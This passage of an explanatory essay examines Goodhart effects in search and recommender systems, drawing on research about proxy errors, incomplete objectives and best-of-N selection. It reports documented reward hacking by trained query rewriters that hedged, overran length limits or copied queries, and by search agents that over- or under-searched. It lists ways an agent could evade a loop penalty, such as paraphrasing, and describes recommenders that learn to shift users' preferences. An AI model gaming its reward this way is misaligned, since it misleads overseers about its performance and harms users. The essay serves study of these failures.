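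*Constructing Goodhart*, an essay about building a formal example of Goodhart's law, denies that plain noise produces a Goodhart effect. It quotes John Maxwell's conclusion that people are "still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". The disagreement with Manheim and Garrabrant is mostly about what counts as a Goodhart effect. They count any collapse in the relationship between proxy and goal, while the essay focuses on cases where optimising gives a worse result than doing nothing. The essay's standard seems more useful for a launch decision.

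The last column of the table meets that standard. It adds one flaw to the ranker, which now gives one document in 1,000, chosen at random, a huge score unrelated to the document. Such a document always wins, and on average it is worth 0. A pool of 10 has a 1% chance of containing one, and a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The winner's value therefore rises at first as the pool grows, then falls, and with 10,000 documents the ranker does no better than a random pick.

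This is a crude version of an error with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the general case for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a second model scores them and picks one. They assume that the true value is bounded and independent of the error. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen answer approaches its upper limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, it levels off above the average of the pool. With even heavier tails, it returns to that average.

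An extreme score can come from a high true value or a large error. When errors are normally distributed, each extra unit of error is so improbable that a high true value becomes the better explanation. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extra unit of error is only slightly less probable, so we can no longer infer much about the document from its score.

Normally distributed errors aren't always safe either. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors vary most for the worst answers, strong enough selection picks the worst answers. In one simulation of this failure, the proxy still put about 83% of pairs in the right order, which most people would take as a sign of a decent ranker. The same might happen in search if a ranker is erratic on odd, low-quality pages that were rare in its training data.

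Search pools are much larger than these. If a flaw gave one document in a million a very high score for every query, it would affect 1,300 of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion documents, enough to fill the list its retriever passes on. Staff would notice that at once, but they might not notice a flaw that affected only rare queries.

### When the target leaves something out

The loop rate also ignores things searchers care about, such as whether the answer is right. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives with this defect. In its model, people are better off with more of each of the world's several attributes, but a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and an optimiser keeps raising the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

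Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

In an invented example, revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, while diversity and well-being each start at 7, giving a utility of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, as revenue and engagement quality reach 7.07 and diversity and well-being drop to 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so someone watching only the proxy would not have known when to stop.

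Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which such losses are certain and unlimited. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute satisfy this condition, given some technical assumptions. When the condition holds, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

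The unlimited loss depends heavily on the assumptions that the optimiser never stops, nobody changes the proxy, and the omitted attribute can fall almost without limit. A search company stops tuning at some point, and the worst it can do on correctness is to get every answer wrong. So its losses would be limited, but early gains could still turn into losses.

*Constructing Goodhart* explains why a mature system may reach the losses sooner. People usually agree quickly to a change that improves one measure and harms nothing, so after a few years mostly trade-offs remain. In the essay's example, managers judge a factory by the number of nails it makes. Smaller moulds make more nails, but the nails may be too small to use. Adding machines also makes more nails and doesn't affect their size, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy.

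A proxy is safe for judging a change that can affect the outcome only through that proxy. For example, if two indexes are equally fast and differ only in how many relevant documents they pass to the ranker, counting those documents is a good way to choose between them. The loop rate rarely meets this condition, because repeated queries are mostly a symptom of poor results, and a change can reduce them without improving the results.

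Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small increases in the proxy do increase utility if the proxy covers the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s adds utility at a rate of 1/(2s). At the start, the rate is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so increasing the proxy increases utility. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a rate of 0.1, and increasing the proxy further no longer increases utility. The result holds only near the starting point, and only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If the optimiser might lower diversity for practically no gain in revenue, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

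Including the real goal in the reward is not always enough. *Constructing Goodhart* deals with a proxy that replaces the goal, whereas *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an artificial case in which an agent receives a large reward for reaching its goal and a small one for being at a stepping stone on the way. Suppose the agent gets 100 for each visit to the goal, which takes 1,000 steps, and 5 for each step it spends at the stepping stone. Going for the goal then yields 0.1 per step, so the agent gets more by staying at the stepping stone forever. If staff reward a search agent for correct answers and add a small bonus for avoiding loops, they should calculate how much reward it could get from the bonus alone.

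### Whether there is only one turning point

If true value can rise and then fall only once as the team pushes harder, the team can stop at the first decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues, with a theorem, that as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

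That leaves four possible patterns for the true reward: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If a search engine optimized for the number of queries, which rose during the Bing bug because results got worse, the true reward could easily fall from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, and this is too general. Suppose a ranker sorts documents from worst to best by score. The documents between the 50% and 90% marks are worth 1, those in the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. The average value of the best of n documents is then

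V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The value is 0.40 when choosing from one document, 0.61 from three, 0.05 from 45 and 0.63 from 1,000. It rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The proof appears to go wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The mistake could matter in practice, because a team that stopped at the first decline would get 0.61, while choosing from 5,000 documents would give 0.99.

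Gui and colleagues supply the missing condition. Let Q(u) be the average true value of documents at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The value of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

The factor N · uᴺ⁻¹ describes where the winner is likely to rank. For N = 1,000, the winner comes from the top 0.07% half the time, so the formula depends almost entirely on the right-hand end of Q. Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. If true value rises with the ranker's score up to some point and then only falls, V can have at most one peak as selection gets stronger, so it is safe to stop at the first decline. In the counterexample, Q rises, falls and rises again.

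An experiment by Khalaf and colleagues fits the single-peaked case. They built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As they selected from more answers, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### A proxy that misses strong preferences

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies when ranking by engagement lowers users' utility, and finds that much of the lost utility can be recovered with little loss of engagement. In its model, a platform shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Everyone gets the same basic utility V from popular items. A small share p of users gets (1 − p)/p from niche items and the rest get −1, so niche items are worth 0 on average, the same as picking nothing. Each option's utility also varies randomly, and the user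 picks the best option.

If p is 0.01, one user in a hundred gets a value of 99 from niche items. Engagement in this model counts every pick the same, whether the item was worth 1 or 99 to the user. Besbes and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items.

The alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item. It switches to two popular items once the user's choices make a taste for niche items seem less likely than at the start. For V = 1 and very small p, a fairly patient platform loses 0.12% of its engagement and raises average utility by 53.4%, where "fairly patient" means that it values each visit at 99% of the one before. A platform that values only the current visit loses 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. For V of at least 1/3, the relative gain in utility approaches a value of at least 1/(V + 1) as the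 platform becomes more patient, which is 50% when V is 1.

These gains depend on the rather extreme assumption that as p shrinks and fewer users like niche items, each of those users gets more out of them. The group therefore adds about 1 to average utility however small it is. Everyone else does slightly worse, with an expected utility of 1.41 from a mixed page compared with 1.86 from two popular items. Users as a whole are better off only if one person's enormous gain can make up for many people's small losses.

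Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with a wider range of tastes and a simpler policy that doesn't require knowing how tastes are distributed. Engagement and utility conflicted only when strong niche tastes were rare enough. In those cases, a patient platform could still raise utility a lot while losing little engagement.

A search page usually has more than two places, so mixing the results should do even less harm. If most employees who type "leave policy" want their holiday allowance and a few need the rules on bereavement leave, ranking purely by clicks might fill the page with holiday documents. Giving one of ten places to bereavement leave hardly affects the majority, and the company doesn't have to measure how much that result matters to the few who need it.

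### What to check before launch

The evidence also counts against the claim that proxies always fail. Gui and colleagues tested 13 scoring models on five tasks, with 32 language-model answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. In one of these six, correctness peaked when the model chose between two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three others, any selection reduced correctness, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The study did not involve search, and 32 answers is a tiny pool by search standards, so it shows only that a proxy can remain useful under moderate selection.

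A search team can run a similar check. For each of 200 queries, staff draw random pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 documents, take the document the ranker scores highest in each pool, and ask people to judge those documents without seeing the scores. In the glitch example, the judgments would average about 1.08, 1.60 and 0.84 for the three pool sizes, and the drop from 1.60 to 0.84 would be obvious.

Gui and colleagues used half of their data to check for bad top ranks and choose a smaller pool. On the other half, the smaller pool improved correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller pool would help about as well as this check did. The check's main advantage is that it also shows the pool size at which the problem starts. Its results don't extend to pools larger than the ones people have judged, so a team that tests up to 1,000 documents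 has no guarantee for a million.

Judging documents doesn't reveal causal failures, because a new feature can change why people stop searching even when the documents are fine. To test the answer box, staff could give participants questions with known answers and show some of them wrong answers. If participants repeat their queries less after seeing a wrong answer than they do with no answer box, the feature can lower the loop rate without helping anyone. The company should run this test with 50 paid participants before it tries the feature on customers.

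## Training query rewriters and search agents on the target

So far the staff in the example have used the loop rate to choose between finished versions of the search system. They could also train a model on it, adjusting the model's parameters to lower the rate. Query rewriters and search agents are both trained on such scores, and researchers have documented several cases in which they learned something other than what was intended.

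The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same question several times, and what counts is how an attempt's score, called the reward, compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents this way, with five attempts per question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of the five answers are correct, the correct attempts get an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong ones get −0.82. Every word the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a useless query becomes more likely if the attempt ended in a correct answer.

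### Rewriters that hedged and copied

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a query rewriter for a large short-video search engine. Someone watches a video and then types a query, and a language model uses both to write a fuller query. Nobody can say what the correct rewrite is, so Wen and colleagues score rewrites with the relevance model that ranks videos on the live service. Leaving out a small term for randomly chosen videos, the score is

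S(clicked)^1.1 / S(skipped)

where S is the relevance model's average rating of the videos that people clicked on or skipped. The rewriter produces 30 candidates for each query and learns to prefer the two best to the two worst.

In a pilot, the rewriter learned to exploit this score in two ways. First, it added phrases naming several things the person might have meant, such as rewriting "jaguar" as "jaguar the animal or jaguar car review" (an invented example). The relevance model scores videos slightly higher when they share words with the query, and clicked videos tend to cover more meanings than skipped ones, so the extra words raised the numerator more than the denominator. Second, the rewriter exceeded its limit of 30 tokens (word pieces). The relevance model rated only the text before the cutoff, as it would on the live service, so the excess length was not penalised.

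The scores kept improving while this happened. Wen and colleagues caught the problem because they also tracked the average length of the rewrites, which crept up week by week, and the share that hit the limit, which rose sharply. They then changed the reward to

reward = score × min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c

where L is the length in tokens and c is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit and 0 if it didn't. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses about 3% of its score. The penalty is mild on purpose, so that one long rewrite costs little while a general drift towards long ones adds up.

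To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained the model twice on the same week of data, once without it and once with it. With the penalty, the share of rewrites that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. The main reward rose from 1.334 to 1.352, but the paper defines that reward to include the penalty, so having fewer truncated rewrites would by itself raise it by about 1.3%, which is nearly the whole gain. The relevance score for clicked videos, which doesn't include the penalty, rose by 5%. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't fit well with the explanation above, because fewer hedges should have lowered that score.

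The paper's abstract places this incident in production, but the fuller account puts it in the pilot, before the five months of live operation. In two live A/B tests, people changed their queries significantly less often when the search engine used the rewrites, though Wen and colleagues don't give the size of the reduction. They interpret it as direct evidence that people got what they wanted at the first attempt. The reduction alone would be as ambiguous as the loop rate, but clicks, long clicks and relevance scores improved too. It also helps that the training reward didn't include query changes, so the rewriter had not learned to reduce them for their own sake.

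A rewriter can also learn to leave the query unchanged. Teng Wang and colleagues (2025), at the phone maker OPPO, reproduced earlier training methods in laboratory experiments for *SAGE* (Strategy-Adaptive Generation Engine), which shares only its short title with LinkedIn's paper. The models ended up copying the user's query word for word. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results.

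Copying was a safe choice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the original queries already scored 0.663. Rewrites by the small model that Teng Wang and colleagues used, before any training, scored 0.637, so rewriting made things worse on average and the model had little reason to keep trying. They added a fixed penalty p for copying:

final reward = base reward − p, if the rewrite is identical to the original query

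final reward = base reward, otherwise

They also changed the prompt to encourage new wordings and gave the model five rewriting strategies to choose from. Their best version reached 0.696. The penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by changing one unimportant word.

Teng Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, which is debatable. If the original query is the best one available, copying it serves the user. CoRe trains its model to prefer the original query when it outscores every rewrite by a set margin. The stronger objection to the OPPO result is that the model had stopped exploring rewrites even though better ones existed. GPT-4.1, with no special training, scored 0.712 on the same questions.

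### What agents learn from correct answers alone

Teams that train search agents often reward only the final answer and hope that good searching will follow. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way in the laboratory, and it learned to search too much. By training step 50, it searched for almost every question, including those it could have answered from memory. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. This reward doesn't penalize extra searches, and they occasionally help.

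The 50% figure comes from one training run and doesn't hold for every agent trained with this reward. Tang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a published agent that learned from final answers too, and found that 18.9% of the searches by its 7-billion-parameter version were redundant.

Some agents with the same kind of reward have the opposite fault and search too little. For *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) logged everything that several agents did. A 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 made only 296 searches for 7,405 HotpotQA questions, so it answered nearly all of them from memory. The 7-billion-parameter version made about 18,400 searches for the same questions. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't determine how much an agent searches, which may depend heavily on the model's size and on how it behaved before training.

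Wang, Wei and colleagues list three faults in such agents: answering without searching, repeating a query, and sending a broken or empty query. Their 3-billion-parameter agent answered correctly in 20% of attempts with at least one of these faults and 52% of attempts with none. But about two thirds of the attempts in which this agent failed to retrieve the answer had none of the faults, and the share was about four fifths for a larger agent, so preventing repeated queries would not fix most of these failures.

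### Charging for repeats and searches

Wang, Wei and colleagues also came close to testing the company's idea directly. They trained agents in two stages. In the first, an attempt earned 1 point if the retrieved text contained the right answer, and in the second, if the agent gave the right answer. One variant subtracted 0.2 points during the first stage from any attempt with a fault such as a duplicate or invalid query.

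At the end of the first stage, 5.1% of the penalised agent's attempts had faults, compared with 14.6% without the penalty. But after the second stage, the penalised agent averaged 34.7% correct answers over seven sets of questions, and the other agent averaged 36.3%. The penalised agent did worse mostly on questions that take several searches. It scored 30.6% on Bamboogle, which has such questions, compared with 34.7% for the other agent. On PopQA, which has simpler questions, both scored 39.7%. The average difference is small, but it goes against the idea that fewer repeats mean better searching.

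Even without a penalty, two-stage training had already reduced the share of faulty attempts to 7.0%, from 23.4% for an agent that learned only from final answers. Presumably the agent needed to repeat itself less once it had learned to write better queries. The first-stage reward could also be exploited. When that stage lasted more than about 50 steps, the agent kept getting better at retrieving text that contained the answer but abruptly got worse at giving the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore switch to the second stage just before that point.

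Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on searches. The agent searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of the unpenalised agent, and training collapsed around step 250.

A fixed penalty for each search can make sense in theory. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.2, the agent should search again only when that raises its chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. A company that thinks this is too strict can lower the penalty. The difficulty is in how the agent learns. Suppose all five attempts at a hard question fail, and one also gets a penalty of 0.2 for repeating a query. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.2. The advantage formula gives −2 to the attempt with the repeat and +0.5 to each of the other four. Training then makes those four wrong answers more likely because their attempts didn't repeat a query.

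Lowering the penalty to 0.02 wouldn't help in this case, because the standard deviation shrinks with it and the advantages stay the same. The effect disappears only if the penalty is zero or if differences in correctness are much larger than the penalty. A loop penalty's pressure on an agent to give up is therefore strongest on hard questions, where every attempt fails.

Tang and colleagues note that the agent's need to search also changes as it learns, which adds another difficulty. Their agent could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, so a rule for when to search that was right early in training would be wrong later.

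Their remedy has the agent attempt each question both with and without search during training, and sorts the questions by the results:

- If at least two attempts without search are correct, the agent doesn't need to search, and every search costs a fixed amount.
- If no attempt without search is correct but some attempt with search is, the agent needs to search. It pays only for searches beyond the smallest number that any correct attempt used.
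- In all other cases searching is free.

Suppose the correct attempts at a question that needs searching used two, three and five searches. With a penalty of 0.1 for each search beyond two, they lose 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a wrong answer can't score higher by using fewer searches. Tang and colleagues also apply the penalties only after accuracy has stopped improving, so that the agent learns to search before it learns to search less.

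With the 3-billion-parameter model, this agent answered 45.8% of questions correctly with 1.13 searches per question. The best rival, HiPRAG, reached 43.6% with 1.89 searches. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPRAG was slightly more accurate (49.8% against 48.7%) but made more searches per question (2.19 against 0.97). Redundant searches made up 6.3% of the larger agent's total.

Tang and colleagues also tried weaker versions of the remedy on the smaller model.

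| Version of the training | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full remedy | 1.13 | 45.8% |
| Questions sorted once, before training | 1.07 | 42.8% |
| One correct answer from memory is enough to make every search cost something | 1.05 | 43.1% |
| Charges from the start | 0.95 | 40.9% |

Someone who chose the version with the fewest searches would choose the least accurate one. This is the same problem as in the example of 1,000 tasks, but with real agents.

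The remedy has weaknesses that matter for a company. The smallest number of searches may come from a lucky guess. If the agent guessed right after a single search in one attempt, the rule penalizes the two further searches it made to check the same answer in another. By design, the rule also trains the agent to answer from memory whenever its memory was right during training. That is sensible for trivia and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but a company's leave policy may change next month, and the agent would keep giving the old answer.

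### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Repeated queries are associated with failure. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same search tool and 830 hard questions about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 documents. It counted a query as a repeat if its word overlap with the previous query was at least 0.85, using essentially the formula that Hassan and colleagues applied to people's queries. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, repeated a query in 5.0% of its moves and answered 38.0% of the questions correctly. The strongest, GLM 5.1, almost never repeated a query and answered 74.1% correctly.

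Across the six agents, the rank correlation between repeating and accuracy was −0.83, and Liu and colleagues call repeating the cleanest behavioural predictor of failure. But six agents is a very small sample, and five of them repeated themselves in 1.5% of moves or less. One agent seemed to repeat itself far more often, until Liu and colleagues noticed that the search tool was rejecting many of its calls because of their format. A penalty based on the raw count would have punished that agent for retrying after an error.

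When Liu and colleagues compared agents on the same question, those that repeated themselves more were less likely to find the documents that contained the answer. But once they accounted for how much of the evidence an agent had found, repetition was no longer linked to correctness. On the 366 questions where some agents found a key document and others didn't, the agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

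The most likely explanation is that poor queries miss the evidence, which leads to both a wrong answer and more attempts. Penalising repeats gives the agent a reason to change what it does after a query fails but doesn't improve the queries, which makes this a causal Goodhart effect. Repeating can be a good predictor if it accompanies failure in data from agents that were never penalised for it, but it is a good training target only if it stays tied to failure as the agent learns the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

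An agent can search for a long time without repeating itself. Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, close to the best result, although it averaged 27 rounds of searching per question and GLM 5.1 averaged fewer than 11. It mostly tried new angles, and only 0.8% of its moves were repeats. One question asked for the official bird of a state, identified by clues about things like its capital and population. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states one by one and reached the right answer, the mountain bluebird of Idaho, after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 misread a clue, settled on a state in India and made the other clues fit. Kimi K2.6 was right and GLM 5.1 wrong on 68 of the 830 questions, and the reverse was true on 109.

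A penalty for every search would discourage Kimi K2.6's method, while a penalty for near-identical queries would do so only occasionally. If an agent sends a query of ten different words and then swaps "Idaho" for "Oregon", the two queries share nine words, and their similarity is 9 / (10 + 10 − 9), or about 0.82. That is above the 0.8 threshold in the company's definition of a loop, so a systematic check of several states could count as a loop.

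An agent under a loop penalty could learn at least these ways to avoid it:

- It could stop early. Tang and colleagues observed this with their fixed penalty on searches, when searching fell sharply and accuracy fell with it.
- It could answer from memory. Pezzuti and colleagues observed this in an agent without any loop penalty, so a penalty isn't needed to produce it, though it would presumably add to the temptation.
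- It could paraphrase, sending the same request in words different enough to fall below the threshold. None of these studies demonstrates this. Wang, Wei and colleagues penalised identical queries, so a paraphrase would have escaped their count, and they don't report how many there were.
- It could alternate between two queries, so that no query resembles the one just before it. This is a guess from the way Liu and colleagues count repeats, and nobody in these studies reports it.

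Paraphrasing is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the loop rate and the number of duplicate queries would both improve even if the agent's searches found nothing new. Staff could look for it by counting the searches that return a relevant document not found by the agent's earlier searches. In the study by Liu and colleagues, only 6 to 23% of searches returned one, even though most of the agents rarely repeated a query.

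### Reward hacking or the wrong aim

All the clear failures so far are cases of reward hacking, in which the reward was at fault. CoRe's score rewarded hedging, and the first-stage reward of Wang, Wei and colleagues rewarded retrieving an answer without giving it. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct throughout training, but the system learns a different aim that fits the reward equally well. Better scoring of the training tasks doesn't help there, because the score was already correct.

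*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the classic demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often dodged the obstacles skilfully but passed the coin and ran to the end. Its ability to play had carried over to the new levels, but its aim had not. The failure became much rarer when even a small share of the training levels had the coin elsewhere.

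Shah and colleagues later described a language-model case in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022). The model's prompt contained worked examples that required asking for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. This resembles a redundant search, but the behavior came from examples in a prompt, not from reinforcement learning.

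None of the search studies above establishes goal misgeneralisation, which requires a system to pursue the wrong aim competently. Pezzuti and colleagues report that the small Search-R1 agent that hardly ever searched on HotpotQA took 186 steps on one question from a dataset unlike its training data, but a run that long looks like a breakdown.

Search training contains the kind of ambiguity that made CoinRun go wrong. If a model can already answer its training questions from memory, recalling the answers and searching for them earn the same reward. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, met this problem when they built a medical search agent at Alibaba. They build questions from rare diseases and obscure drugs, then have a strong model try each one without tools. If it succeeds, they make the question harder and test it again. This works like moving the coin during training,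 because recall and search no longer earn the same reward. The method depends on the testing model being able to recall roughly what the trained agent can, so they chose one from the Qwen family.

The company could test its own agent with questions on which few repeats and a correct answer conflict. Staff would write about 200 questions on invented facts, such as the holiday allowance at a fictional subsidiary, so that the agent can't answer from memory. They would prepare each question in four versions:

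- The agent's first query returns the right document.
- The agent's first two queries return only a notice that the index is updating and that the same query may work shortly. The third returns the document.
- The notice appears, but the document never arrives.
- Staff hand the agent the document, and it doesn't have to search.

In the version with the delayed document, an agent must search repeatedly to answer correctly. An agent that succeeds when the document comes at once or when staff hand it over can read the document and answer the question. If the same agent stops after one query when the document is delayed and makes up an allowance, the cause is something other than ability. The version in which the document never arrives identifies agents that have only learned to repeat searches, since a good agent would eventually report that it couldn't find the answer.

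Staff can check whether the training reward was at fault by calculating it for both persisting and stopping. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.2 for each repeated query. An agent that repeats its query twice and then answers correctly earns 0.6, and one that stops with a wrong answer earns 0. Persisting earns more, so an agent that stops anyway may have learned the wrong aim. If the document arrived only after six repeats, persisting would earn −0.2 and stopping would still earn 0. Stopping would then earn the higher reward, so staff should change the reward.

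An agent might also stop in the first of these cases because it has never seen such a notice. Staff can check this by training a second copy with the notice in 5% of the questions, where the next query always returns the document. If this copy retries once on the test questions and then gives up, it has learned what the notice means but still avoids loops. Staff could also train a third copy with some questions that need a loop, to see whether more varied training solves the problem, as it largely did in CoinRun.

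## Letting the system learn from the users it influences

The search agents in the training studies practised on sets of questions that stayed the same whatever the agents did. A deployed search engine learns from logs of how people reacted to the results it showed them. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the behaviour it later learns from. Sometimes the loop only distorts the record of what people want. But results can also change what people want, and then a system may score better by changing its users' preferences than by providing what they already wanted.

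### Correcting clicks for position

Suppose documents A and B answer a query equally well, but A happens to have 3 clicks and B has 2. A ranker that sorts by clicks puts A first. People click more on whatever comes first, which is called position bias. If the first position draws 70% of the clicks on two equally good documents, then after 100 more clicks the expected totals are 73 for A and 32 for B, and A looks more than twice as good as B because of one early click.

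*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) uses the MusicLab experiment as an example with real people. Participants judged songs by unknown artists, listed with the most downloaded first. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups. Quality, which the experimenters measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly.

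One correction divides each document's new clicks by the share that its place would draw anyway:

A: 70 / 0.7 = 100

B: 30 / 0.3 = 100

This makes the documents equal again if the 70% measures the effect of position alone. If engineers take the figure from ordinary logs, where better documents usually come first, the figure also reflects some of the difference in quality. Suppose position alone would produce a 60 to 40 split, and A gets 70 of 100 clicks partly because it is better. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 hides A's advantage, whereas dividing by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 117 for A and 75 for the other document. Engineers can measure the effect of position by swapping the two documents at random for some searchers.

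The correction also magnifies chance variation, because a click in the lower place counts more than twice as much as one in the upper place. If the clicks happen to split 75 to 25, the corrected totals are 107 and 83. A document that nobody sees has no clicks to correct.

Dividing by exposure also assumes that seeing a document doesn't change how much people like it. This is nearly true for a page about holiday allowances, but it may not be for music or politics.

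### How interest can run away

Many recommender systems, which choose items for people without waiting for a query, also assume that people's preferences are fixed. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that a common design, which gives each viewer and each item an embedding, makes this assumption implicitly. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption.

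The state of its model is a number µ for each item or category of items, which is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. In the simulations, a user who sees an item clicks on it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−µ))

A click then raises µ by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers µ by δ. If δ is 0.01, someone who starts at µ = 1 clicks 73% of the time, so the increases outnumber the decreases. After about 280 showings µ reaches 3, and the person clicks 95% of the time. Someone who starts at −1 typically moves the other way, and their click rate falls from 27% to 5%.

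Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved by

distance = √( Σ (µₜ(a) − µ₀(a))² )

where the sum covers all items a, µ₀ is the interest at the start and µₜ the interest at time t. They call the interest weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed every limit at some time, even if it later shrinks again. It is strongly degenerate if the distance is certain to grow without limit and stay large. A score that goes up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin is weakly degenerate but not strongly.

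Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy follows if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random from a range centred on zero, so it was negative for about half of the items. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as when one recipe for lentil soup is enough, and interest keeps returning towards zero. Their claim that interest in every item must tend to plus or minus infinity therefore can't be right for those items.

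An accurate model can speed up degeneracy because it finds the items that the user already likes most. The user probably clicks on them, which raises the user's interest and keeps those items on the page. In a simulation with 100 items and five places, a recommender with the exact values of µ moved users' interests faster than two standard methods that learned from clicks, and much faster than random choice. Choosing the items with the largest δ moved interests fastest, and Jiang and colleagues note that this strategy also maximises long-run clicks in this model.

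Random exploration slows degeneracy by spreading recommendations across more items. A purely random recommender shows each of the 100 items 5% of the time, while one with a fixed top five shows those five every time. But a little randomness can speed degeneracy up. The recommender given µ tended to keep showing the items that started highest, and slight noise in its scores led it to show items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneracy.

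A growing pool of items also helps, because the recommender can limit how often it shows any one item if the pool grows at least in proportion to time. With a fixed pool, it must keep repeating at least one item forever. But new items help only if the recommender shows them, and in the simulations the two recommenders with perfect knowledge produced runaway feedback however fast the pool grew. An "item" can also be a whole category, so a hundred new football videos may add nothing new for someone who already watches football.

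Variety can also benefit the platform. Agarwal and Brown (2022) argue in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* that when people's tastes adapt to their past choices, it may be hard to draw them away from a narrow set of items, even if those items later earn the platform less.

Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern a system that recommends items forever to a single user, whose interests no company can observe directly. The researchers believe that a person's own patterns of response determine whether their interests shift without limit, and that the recommender only changes how fast this happens. In support, they cite a study of Facebook by Bakshy and colleagues, in which people's own choices narrowed what they saw more than the algorithm did.

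### When changing the user pays

A recommender can change people as a by-product of showing them what they like. It can also learn to change them because doing so raises its reward. A one-step recommender picks whatever is most likely to get the next click. Long-horizon reinforcement learning also counts later clicks, so it can reward a recommendation for changing the user in ways that make those clicks more likely.

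Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this with five simulated users, each with fixed starting probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. For the "strong left" user, these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each time this user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, until the probability reaches a limit of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists' probabilities don't change.

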